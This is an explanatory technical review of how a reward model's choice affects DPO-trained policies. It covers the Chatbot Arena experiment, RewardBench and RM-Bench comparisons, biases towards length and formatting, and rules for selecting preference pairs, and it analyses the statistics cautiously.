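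For each prompt, the response that a labeller scored highest became the chosen one. To pick the rejected one, the researchers drew a rank at random and took the response the labeller had placed there. They used the same draw for every labeller, so if the draw was 9, each labeller's top response was paired with its own ninth. The gap in rank was therefore the same for every labeller, but the responses could differ. A labeller in this experiment thus determines which of the 16 responses DPO will make more likely, as well as the order within a pair.

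DPO then ran on each set of 8,000 pairs with the same settings, including β = 0.1, and produced nine policies. From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. The site collected 12,190 votes from roughly 6,100 people, and each model appeared in about 2,030 of them.

The table gives the resulting Arena scores and three of the PPE measurements. "Human votes" is the share of earlier Chatbot Arena votes that the reward model predicts correctly. "Checkable answers" is the share of pairs in which it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. "Model ranking" is the correlation between its ranking of 20 well-known language models and people's ranking of them.

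| Labeller | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval | Human votes | Checkable answers | Model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 |
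| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – | – |
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | – | – | – |

### What the choice of labeller changed

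DPO with the best labeller raised the starting model's score by 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the trained model wins about 55% of direct comparisons with the starting model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 50 points higher than the starting model. Training on 8,000 well-labelled pairs therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one, as judged by these voters.

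The top four policies were clearly better than the starting model, since their intervals lie entirely above its interval. The ArmoRM policy was probably a little better. The remaining four scored between 1172 and 1176, slightly below the starting model but well within the margin of error, so voters saw no benefit from training on those four reward models' labels. Because the experiment didn't include a policy trained on random labels, it is unclear whether these labels supplied almost no useful information or improved some answers and made others worse.

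Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest, while one trained with a 7-billion-parameter labeller came third. Within the InternLM2 family, the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter model.

The successful labellers may only have trained the policy to write longer answers, which Arena voters tend to like. A baseline that rewards only length predicted 59.8% of the earlier human votes, beating three of the nine labellers. On votes where people had preferred the shorter response, Nemotron was the most accurate labeller, at 62.7%, but its policy ranked last, while InternLM2-7B was right only 45.8% of the time and its policy ranked third.

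Frick and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the Arena scores with the effects of length and Markdown formatting removed. The best policy's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32, and the InternLM2-7B policy's lead fell from 26 to 24. The top five stayed in the same order. Length and formatting account for only a small part of the differences, although this kind of adjustment can't remove every stylistic preference.

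### Which measurements predicted the result

For the human-vote measurements, Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes on pairs of responses from 20 language models, excluding ties from accuracy. For checkable answers, they took 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following precise instructions. Each prompt came with 32 responses from a single model, so the reward model had to tell right answers from wrong ones written in much the same style.

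They conclude that accuracy on human votes was the best overall predictor of a policy's Arena score. The correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.71, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line and 0 that there is no linear relationship. Each extra percentage point of accuracy went with about four extra Arena points. For average accuracy on checkable answers, the correlation is 0.60. Maths was the most informative of the five tests, with a correlation of 0.75, calculated the same way.

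Model ranking, by contrast, had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of −0.05. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual votes, at 56.6%, but the highest model-ranking score, at 0.95. Ranking 20 language models means averaging over hundreds of comparisons for each, so a reward model can be wrong on 43% of pairs and still put the models in nearly the right order, provided its mistakes don't consistently favour particular models. DPO trains directly on the label for each pair, without averaging out these mistakes first. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the same experiment, accordingly suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

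A reward model's accuracy in its weakest area predicted Arena scores better than its average accuracy did. The researchers divided the human votes into six overlapping groups (hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths and pairs of similar responses) and put the accuracies in each group on a common scale. As they moved from each reward model's best groups towards its worst, the correlation between accuracy and Arena scores rose, peaking at 0.80. InternLM2-20B, for example, averaged 61.0% but scored 59.0% on similar responses, while InternLM2-7B never fell below 60.8%. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

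Among these nine reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the older benchmark, went with a lower Arena score for the policy. But the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a correlation within such a narrow range can differ greatly from the correlation across all reward models. The result is a good reason not to choose between leading reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that a reward model with a terrible score would make an equally good labeller.

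### How much nine policies can establish

The main result in the paper's conclusion is a correlation of 0.77 between PPE measurements and the quality of the trained policies. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation could be strong enough for PPE measurements to replace most trial training runs, or so weak that accuracy would explain only 5% of the variation between policies. The correlation calculated from overall accuracy is 0.71, with an even wider interval of 0.08 to 0.93.

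These intervals also assume that somebody chose the measurement in advance. Frick and colleagues computed 74 correlations across the same nine policies, using seven measurements in each of seven categories of human votes and five measurements on each of five checkable tests. With nine policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If none of the measurements had any predictive value, about two of the 74 correlations would still be expected to exceed 0.67. The small differences between the leading measurements, such as 0.71 for all human votes and 0.80 for the weakest category, therefore deserve little confidence.

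Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy and produced the best policies. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score drops from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. Among the other seven, OffsetBias had one of the lowest accuracies, but its policy was 24 points better than the one trained with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had the highest accuracy of the seven. The experiment supports the claim that the two most accurate labellers were also the best, but it provides very little evidence about how to choose among the rest.

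Four of the study's nine authors also helped build Athene. This can't have influenced the votes, because users didn't know which model they were judging, but it could have influenced less visible decisions, such as which measurements to feature. An independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual.

Comparing reward models from the same developer is slightly more encouraging. In each of the three families with two members (Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork), the model that was more accurate on human votes produced the higher-scoring policy. But a larger gap in accuracy didn't always come with a larger gap in score. The two Skywork models differed by 5.8 percentage points in accuracy, and their policies differed by 3 Arena points, well within the margin of error. The two InternLM2 models differed by only 1.1 percentage points, yet their policies differed by 31 Arena points.

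The experiment needed more labellers and more than one policy per labeller, not more votes. The nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the voting error on each is only about 5, so most of the variation between the policies doesn't come from voting error. But each reward model was used to train only one policy, and the confidence intervals don't include the random variation between repeated training runs.

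The setting was also narrow, with one starting model, one round of offline DPO and the same training settings for every labeller. Some labellers might have produced better policies with a different β or learning rate. The votes used to measure accuracy, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The accuracy measurement therefore matches the outcome well, and a reward model whose scores fit Arena users' preferences has an advantage at every stage. Accuracy on Arena votes may be a weaker predictor of quality for a policy meant to write legal summaries or answer medical questions.

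All nine labellers were conventional reward models. Several prompted language models predicted the human votes more accurately than any of the nine, with GPT-4o reaching 67.7% under one of the two prompts tested, but no policy was trained on their labels.

### A more accurate labeller trained on the same preferences

Reward models from different developers differ not only in accuracy but also in training data, size and the kinds of mistakes they make, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) made a cleaner comparison by building two labellers from the same base model and the same 5,000 human-readable preference examples, then training a policy with each.

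Both labellers are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. The simpler one, which the paper calls a reasoning reward model, was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the preferred response. C2 adds a second model that writes a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the two responses. In a preliminary test on difficult pairs, good rubrics raised the accuracy of the labeller built on Qwen3-8B from about 61% to 75%, but bad ones lowered it to 49%.

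To deal with this, Kawabata and Sugawara generated 16 rubrics for each training example and measured how each one changed the base model's confidence in the correct answer. They paired the most helpful rubric with the most misleading one and used these preference pairs to train the rubric writer with DPO. They also trained the labeller on the same rubrics to classify whether a rubric is trustworthy. If the labeller classifies a rubric as misleading, it compares the responses again without the rubric.

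To train the policies, they took 20,000 new prompts, sampled eight responses to each and used the labeller to pick the pairs through a knockout-style tournament. They ran the experiment on two base models. Tulu3-8B-SFT had been trained only on example answers, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been through several stages of further training. In the table, labeller accuracy is the average over four preference benchmarks. The last two columns are win rates, judged by GPT-4o for AlpacaEval 2.0 and by GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard.

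| Policy | Labeller accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before DPO | – | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Tulu 3, reasoning reward model | 55.0% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Tulu 3, C2 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3, before DPO | – | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3, reasoning reward model | 74.7% | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3, C2 | 78.5% | 40.9% | 74.6% |

The more accurate labeller produced the better policy in every comparison. For Tulu 3, raising average labeller accuracy by 3.3 percentage points roughly doubled DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, from 6.2 points to 12.2. For Qwen3, a slightly larger improvement in labeller accuracy increased the gain by only 2.7 points.

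The gains for Tulu 3 are unlikely to be due to chance, but those for Qwen3 are less certain. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counted as a simple win or loss, the difference between two independent win rates near 40% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, close to the size of the Qwen3 gain. The real error should be somewhat smaller because the two policies answered the same prompts, and the Arena-Hard results also show a gain. Random variation in training is probably a smaller concern. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 across five random seeds of DPO on one dataset, though with a different training set-up.

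Qwen3's labellers were about 20 points more accurate than Tulu 3's, yet the policies trained on their labels improved far less. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute this to Qwen3's earlier training, which tends to make a model's responses more alike. If the eight candidates for a prompt are nearly equally good, even a perfect labeller can't find a pair that the policy can learn much from. Qwen3 also started from a much higher level. Labeller accuracy is therefore useful for comparing policies trained from the same starting model, but it doesn't predict how much a different model will gain.

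The experiment used only two labellers for each base model, so it can't show whether policy quality keeps rising with labeller accuracy. A third labeller would have made the test stronger. The accuracy of the reasoning reward model for Tulu 3 rose from 55.0% to 70.4% when a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rubrics, but the main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the resulting labels. Two GPT models stood in for human voters, so the results also depend on how well they match human votes.

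### Other changes to the pairs can matter as much

A labeller can only choose among the responses it receives, and these depend on the prompts. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) kept the labeller fixed and improved the prompts. Their labeller was ArmoRM, and the policy trained on its labels ranked in the middle in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. They took 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback and sampled two responses to each. If ArmoRM gave either response a low score, GPT-4o criticised the instruction against a list of criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and rewrote it. This could happen up to three times. They then used the final pairs for DPO training.

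DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama-3-8B model from 7.5% to 11.9% with the original instructions, and to 18.8% with the rewritten ones. The extra 6.9 points are slightly more than the 6.0 points Tulu 3 gained from C2's better labels, but the models differ, so the comparison doesn't show which improvement is more valuable. For Mistral-7B, rewriting the instructions added only 1.7 points. Still, a pipeline with a middling labeller could be improved a lot without replacing the labeller.

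Lee and colleagues also tested their method with a different reward model, an OpenAssistant model built on the text encoder DeBERTa. They did this to check whether the benefit of rewriting depends on ArmoRM, rather than to compare the two reward models as labellers. In this pipeline, the reward model also determines which instructions GPT-4o rewrites, so replacing it can change the prompts as well as the labels.

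Another of their experiments compares labellers more directly. Over three rounds of sampling, labelling and training, one policy learned from an external reward model's labels and another from labels based on its own implicit reward. Without rewritten instructions, the policy that used its implicit reward had the higher win rate on both MT-Bench (51.9% against 47.8%) and Evol-Instruct (52.3% against 47.0%). MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a four-point difference there could easily be chance. On AlpacaEval the difference in raw win rate was larger, 18.4% against 11.8%, but raw win rates favour long answers. These results don't support the assumption that a separate reward model must be the better labeller, though they don't establish that the implicit reward is better.

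### A benchmark leader that made policies worse

In ActiveUltraFeedback, a study of how to build preference datasets with fewer labels, Melikidze and colleagues needed a labeller to score responses from 30 language models. They considered Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2. In a short appendix remark, they report that they rejected it because using its scores as labels caused "significant degradation of the fine-tuned models" in early experiments.

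They used Qwen3-235B-A22B instead, a large general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each criterion, the researchers average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of taking the single rating it would write. They then average across the four criteria. The decimal scores can separate two responses that would both have received a 5. On roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, whole-number ratings left 14.7% of pairs tied, and the decimal scores left none. The decimal scores also raised the judge's average on RewardBench 2 from 69.8% to 74.4%, still below the Skywork model's.

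The remark is weak evidence. The researchers give no scores for the degraded policies and don't say how many runs they tried or whether they adjusted the training settings for the Skywork labels. The two labellers also differ in almost every respect, including size and how they produce a score, so the failure can't be attributed to any one difference. It also doesn't show that Skywork's reward models are bad in general. The same team based the system that estimates which responses are worth comparing on a smaller model from the same series, because that model was strong at reward modelling.

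The remark is still hard to dismiss because it runs against the researchers' own expectations. They describe RewardBench 2 as highly correlated with performance after training, and they used it to decide how their judge should calculate its scores. They abandoned the benchmark's top-ranked reward model only after seeing the policies trained on that model's labels.

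## Why can a reward model with a higher benchmark score train a worse policy?

A benchmark tests a reward model on pairs of responses that the benchmark's makers assembled. A DPO pipeline applies the reward model to different pairs, often the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses from one policy. A reward model might do well at the first task and badly at the second for several reasons, but researchers have tested few of them directly on DPO.

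### Accuracy counts every pair, but training uses only a few

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. One labeller ranks them A, D, C, B, and another ranks them B, C, D, A. Of the six possible pairs, the first labeller correctly orders only the three that include A, and the second only the three that don't, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 50%. If the pipeline trains on each labeller's top and bottom responses, the first labeller correctly prefers A to B. The second prefers B to A, so DPO trains the policy away from the best response it produced.

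With more responses, the more accurate labeller can even supply the worse pair. For example, a labeller might rank 15 of 16 responses perfectly but put the best one last. It is right on 105 of the 120 pairs, or 87.5%, yet its preference pair rejects the best response. A labeller that puts the best response first and the worst last, but reverses the 14 in between, is right on only 24% of pairs and supplies the ideal preference pair.

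No real labeller behaves like this on every prompt. If mistakes are random, a more accurate labeller will usually pick better extremes too. Accuracy is a misleading measure when mistakes collect at the top or bottom of the ranking. Taking the highest of many scores makes this more likely, because the winning response is often one that the labeller has overrated. The result also depends on how the rejected response is chosen. If it were drawn at random, as Frick and colleagues did, the second labeller in the four-response example would be right two times out of three.

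Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, which affect DPO differently. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and prompted language models on judging single answers to hard maths problems. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before judging, was more accurate than GPT-4.1, at 73.7% against 69.1%, but it accepted 43% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% for GPT-4.1. If each model labelled samples from a policy that is right half the time, about 68% of the answers R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted would be right, against 69% for GPT-4.1. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's higher accuracy would improve only the rejected responses, 86% of which would be wrong, against 69% for GPT-4.1.

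The arithmetic is certain, but whether it explains any real DPO result can only be inferred. The Arena experiment offers an indirect check, because LMArena published a measure of how good a reward model's top pick is among many responses to a checkable question, regardless of how the model orders the rest. Across the nine labellers, the correlation between this measure and the policies' Arena scores, calculated from the published tables, is 0.59, almost the same as the 0.60 for ordinary accuracy. If mistakes at the top of the ranking had been the main problem, the top-pick measure should have predicted the scores better than ordinary accuracy did, though nine policies are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

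### Benchmark pairs can be easier to tell apart

Many benchmarks take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Such pairs are easy to build, but a reward model can score well on them by recognising the strong model's style. When a DPO pipeline samples both responses from the same policy, the reward model can no longer rely on that difference in style, and the two responses are often similar.

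Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,327 cases, to remove the clue. For most cases, GPT-4o wrote both responses. In maths and code, the researchers sampled repeatedly, checked the solutions against known answers or with unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong. In chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct answer. The safety cases pair a refusal with a reply, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies.

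Accuracy depended heavily on how obviously the responses differed. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall average, scored 95.7% on safety, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. The maths and code pairs most resemble a policy's own samples. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so scores on the chat pairs could still overstate a reward model's ability. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, reward models were worst at identifying wrong answers if the models that wrote them had made the mistakes unprompted.

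*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for eight conventional reward models. They scored between 84.8% and 95.1% on RewardBench, but only between 71.5% and 80.0% on RM-Bench pairs written in matching styles. The models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was second on RewardBench with 94.3% but seventh on RM-Bench's matched pairs with 71.9%. Athene-RM-8B was last on RewardBench but second on the matched pairs.

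This agrees with the Arena experiment, where Athene-RM-8B trained the second-best policy and an earlier version of the Skywork model brought no improvement. Other labellers fit this pattern less well. Liu and colleagues' results include five of the nine labellers in that experiment. The most accurate of the five on matched pairs was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose policy was no better than the starting model.

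Zhou and colleagues directly tested the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy DPO trains with it. Their benchmark, Libra Bench, contains 3,740 answers to 204 hard maths problems. Five reasoning models each supplied equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so recognising which model wrote an answer doesn't help to judge it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 55.1%, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers then used seven labellers of varying accuracy to train two policies, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each policy answered every training problem four times, and the labeller marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the solution. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong.

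For both policies, labellers that were more accurate on Libra Bench tended to produce better results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues' own Libra-RM-32B-MATH was the most accurate, at 81.7%. It raised the Qwen policy's success rate from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. The Llama policy improved from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 problems.

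This is good evidence that a well-matched benchmark can predict DPO results, but the match was unusually close. Libra Bench draws 60 of its problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the same competitions used for the final test, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote a fifth of the benchmark's answers. The labellers that reasoned before judging were also more accurate and more useful than those that didn't, so the difference between these two types may explain much of the correlation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of harder pairs from that of testing reward models on the right subject.

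Closer response pairs cannot explain every failure. Melikidze and colleagues rejected the top-scoring reward model on RewardBench 2 after its labels made their policies worse, but their candidate responses came from 30 different language models, much as a benchmark's do.

### A lean towards length and formatting

Reward models often give higher scores to longer or more elaborately formatted responses. Liu and colleagues give an example using three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct description, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66.

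RM-Bench measures the effect by writing every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. Both sets use the same facts and errors, so the difference in accuracy shows how much style affects the reward model's judgments. Peng and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

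Favouring longer answers can also produce a respectable score on a benchmark of human votes. The length-only baseline matched 59.8% of the votes and scored higher than three of the nine Arena labellers. But longer answers were correct less often than shorter ones, and the same rule was right only 46% of the time on checkable questions and 31% on coding questions.

A mild bias in the labeller can produce a strong one in the training data. Suppose that quality and length are independent and normally distributed across a policy's responses, and that the labeller gives length half as much weight as quality. Given two random responses, it picks the better one 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. If the pipeline instead pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, the chosen response is better in almost every pair, but it is also longer in nearly 90% of them, compared with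 50% for an unbiased labeller.

Almost every label in this example is right, but the chosen responses still tend to be longer. The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy can achieve this by learning what makes an answer good or by learning to write longer answers. If the chosen response is longer in 90% of the pairs, training will reinforce both, and the policy may then write long answers to questions that need only a sentence.

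This account of DPO is an inference from the loss and the way the pipeline selects pairs. The closest experiment in RM-Bench used PPO. Liu and colleagues compared four policies, each trained with a reward model that had learned from a different preference dataset, and measured how far each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto fell after a correction for length and formatting. The scores fell less for policies whose reward models were more accurate on the hard chat comparisons. This supports a link between the reward model's style bias and the policy's, but four reward models are too few to establish how strong the link is.

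In the Arena experiment, reward models that were less influenced by style didn't always train better DPO policies, as both the votes for shorter answers and RM-Bench show. Of the five Arena labellers in Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench results, Nemotron had the highest accuracy on hard comparisons (56.1%), but its policy came last. InternLM2-7B had the lowest accuracy (45.1%), and its policy was the best of the five. LMArena reports that accuracy on human votes predicted the style-corrected Arena scores slightly less well than the original scores, whereas accuracy on checkable answers predicted both equally well.

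A style bias therefore harms a policy mainly when its users value something different from the benchmark. Peng and colleagues' own reward models show how much user and benchmark preferences can differ. The team trained these models on 186,000 responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using each user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 83.6% on RewardBench, below all eight conventional reward models, but 68.6% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, above all eight. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about answers that are long and wrong.

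### Leaked questions and different preferences

A high score can also overstate a reward model's ability if its developers trained on the benchmark's questions or similar ones. RewardBench has been public since 2024, and many of its pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which were already well known. Even without training on such questions, developers could have tuned their reward models to the benchmark by keeping whichever version scored best.

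Malik and colleagues found a possible sign that some developers had optimised their reward models for the first version of RewardBench. They trained 120 reward models and compared scores on the benchmark's two versions. The scores agreed closely for these models and less closely for reward models from other developers. But the closer agreement could also have arisen because the 120 models shared a training procedure and some had learned from deliberately reversed labels. Including a few very bad models raises the correlation between almost any two benchmarks. No DPO experiment has compared a labeller trained on the benchmark's questions with an otherwise identical one that wasn't.

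A benchmark can also represent the wrong people's preferences, even if it has no leaks. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers to 2,830 questions, each asked by a particular user. The chosen answer met criteria that mattered to that user, and the rejected one avoided them. Human raters scored both kinds of answer at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's criteria the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

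The reward models were given the question but not the user's history, so their accuracy measures how often a general standard of quality matches one person's preferences. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash used as a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, was less accurate than the much older InternLM2-7B in two of the three areas. InternLM2-7B also beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three, and Arena voters had likewise preferred the policy trained with the smaller model.

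A policy trained with DPO on a labeller's choices learns that labeller's preferences, even if the policy's users have different ones. It is harder to say how much this matters in practice, because Ma and colleagues tested best-of-n and PPO, not DPO.

### Benchmarks built to predict training results

The original RewardBench was released without evidence that its scores predict the quality of trained policies. Developers have tried to provide such evidence for its successors, but mostly with methods other than DPO. The table shows how many reward models they used to check each benchmark's predictions.

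| Benchmark | Best-of-n | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (2024) | – | – | 9 |
| RM-Bench (2024) | – | 4 | – |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 113 | 17 | – |
| Libra Bench (2025) | – | – | 7 |
| Personalized RewardBench (2026) | 6 | 6 | – |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and the PPO policies' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The reported p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each of the four reward models in each of the three areas. Points from the same reward model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

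In Ma and colleagues' comparison of six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so these results don't support their description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor of trained policies. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each reward model judged around a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes each accuracy score precise, but the comparison still includes only six reward models.

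RewardBench 2 has the most extensive tests. Malik and colleagues checked its prompts for overlap with 20 common language model tests, so that a reward model couldn't gain from having seen those tests. They also favoured answers with a verifiable fault over pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. To test how well the benchmark predicts best-of-n results, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT answer each question from seven tests 16 times, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

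PPO gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3 models, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
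| 2 built on Tulu 3 models, with only Skywork's data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Excluding the three deliberately poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is −0.72. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at picking from 16 responses but among the worst for PPO, so poor judgement of the starting policy's answers alone can't explain their poor PPO results.

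Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. PPO worked best when both came from the same line of models and the reward model's training prompts resembled those used for PPO. The gap was similar with a different KL penalty, and other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and PPE, also failed to predict it. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

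It is unknown whether the same advice holds for DPO. In the Arena experiment, Skywork's labeller did not measurably improve the Llama 3.1 policy, though both came from the same model line, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated developer, produced the third-best policy. A shared origin was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good DPO results, although the experiment didn't isolate the effect of origin.

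A reward model's base model could still matter for DPO when the candidate responses come from several models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from closely related models, somewhat higher than other reward models did. This preference can't favour one model over another if all the candidates come from one policy. In a mixed pool, such as the 30 models that Melikidze and colleagues used, it could determine which model's tendencies the policy learns.

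## Does the choice of pairs matter more than the accuracy of the labels?

After a reward model scores several responses to a prompt, the developer must choose two to train on. That choice determines how good each response is, how far apart they are and how likely the label is to be right. When researchers kept the labeller fixed and changed only the rule for choosing pairs, the results of DPO changed a great deal.

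### What each rule asks of the reward model

Suppose random errors blur a reward model's scores so much that it orders only two-thirds of random pairs correctly. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, and the reward model scores 16 responses to each prompt, its labels will be right about this often:

| Pair | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Highest score against second-highest | 58% |
| Two random responses | 67% |
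| Highest score against a random other | 76% |
| Highest score against lowest | 92% |

A mediocre reward model can therefore distinguish the best responses from the worst, but it is little better than chance at ranking the top two. Its scores would need a correlation of about 0.97 with true quality, rather than 0.5, to label 92% of random pairs correctly.

The calculation covers random errors only. Pairing the extremes also magnifies any bias towards length.

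Developers can also create preference pairs without scoring the responses. They generate one response with a large model and one with a small model, and label the large model's as chosen.

### Nine rules compared

In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues tested nine rules for choosing pairs from the responses of 30 language models to the UltraFeedback prompts. The same Qwen3 judge labelled the pairs under every rule except the one based on model size, and every DPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

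Five of the rules use predicted scores. An ensemble of 20 small networks, trained on the pairs labelled so far, predicts each response's score, and the spread of the predictions measures their uncertainty. Each rule picks two responses, and the judge needs to score only those two.

The table gives the judge's mean scores on a 1-to-5 scale and DPO's gains over the starting model in percentage points. The average covers AlpacaEval 2 and tests of school maths, instruction following and truthfulness.

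| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 31.6 | 13.7 |
| Predicted best against predicted worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 25.9 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 28.1 | 12.0 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| Two random responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
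| Best of four against a random one of the rest | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Safest winner against its closest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

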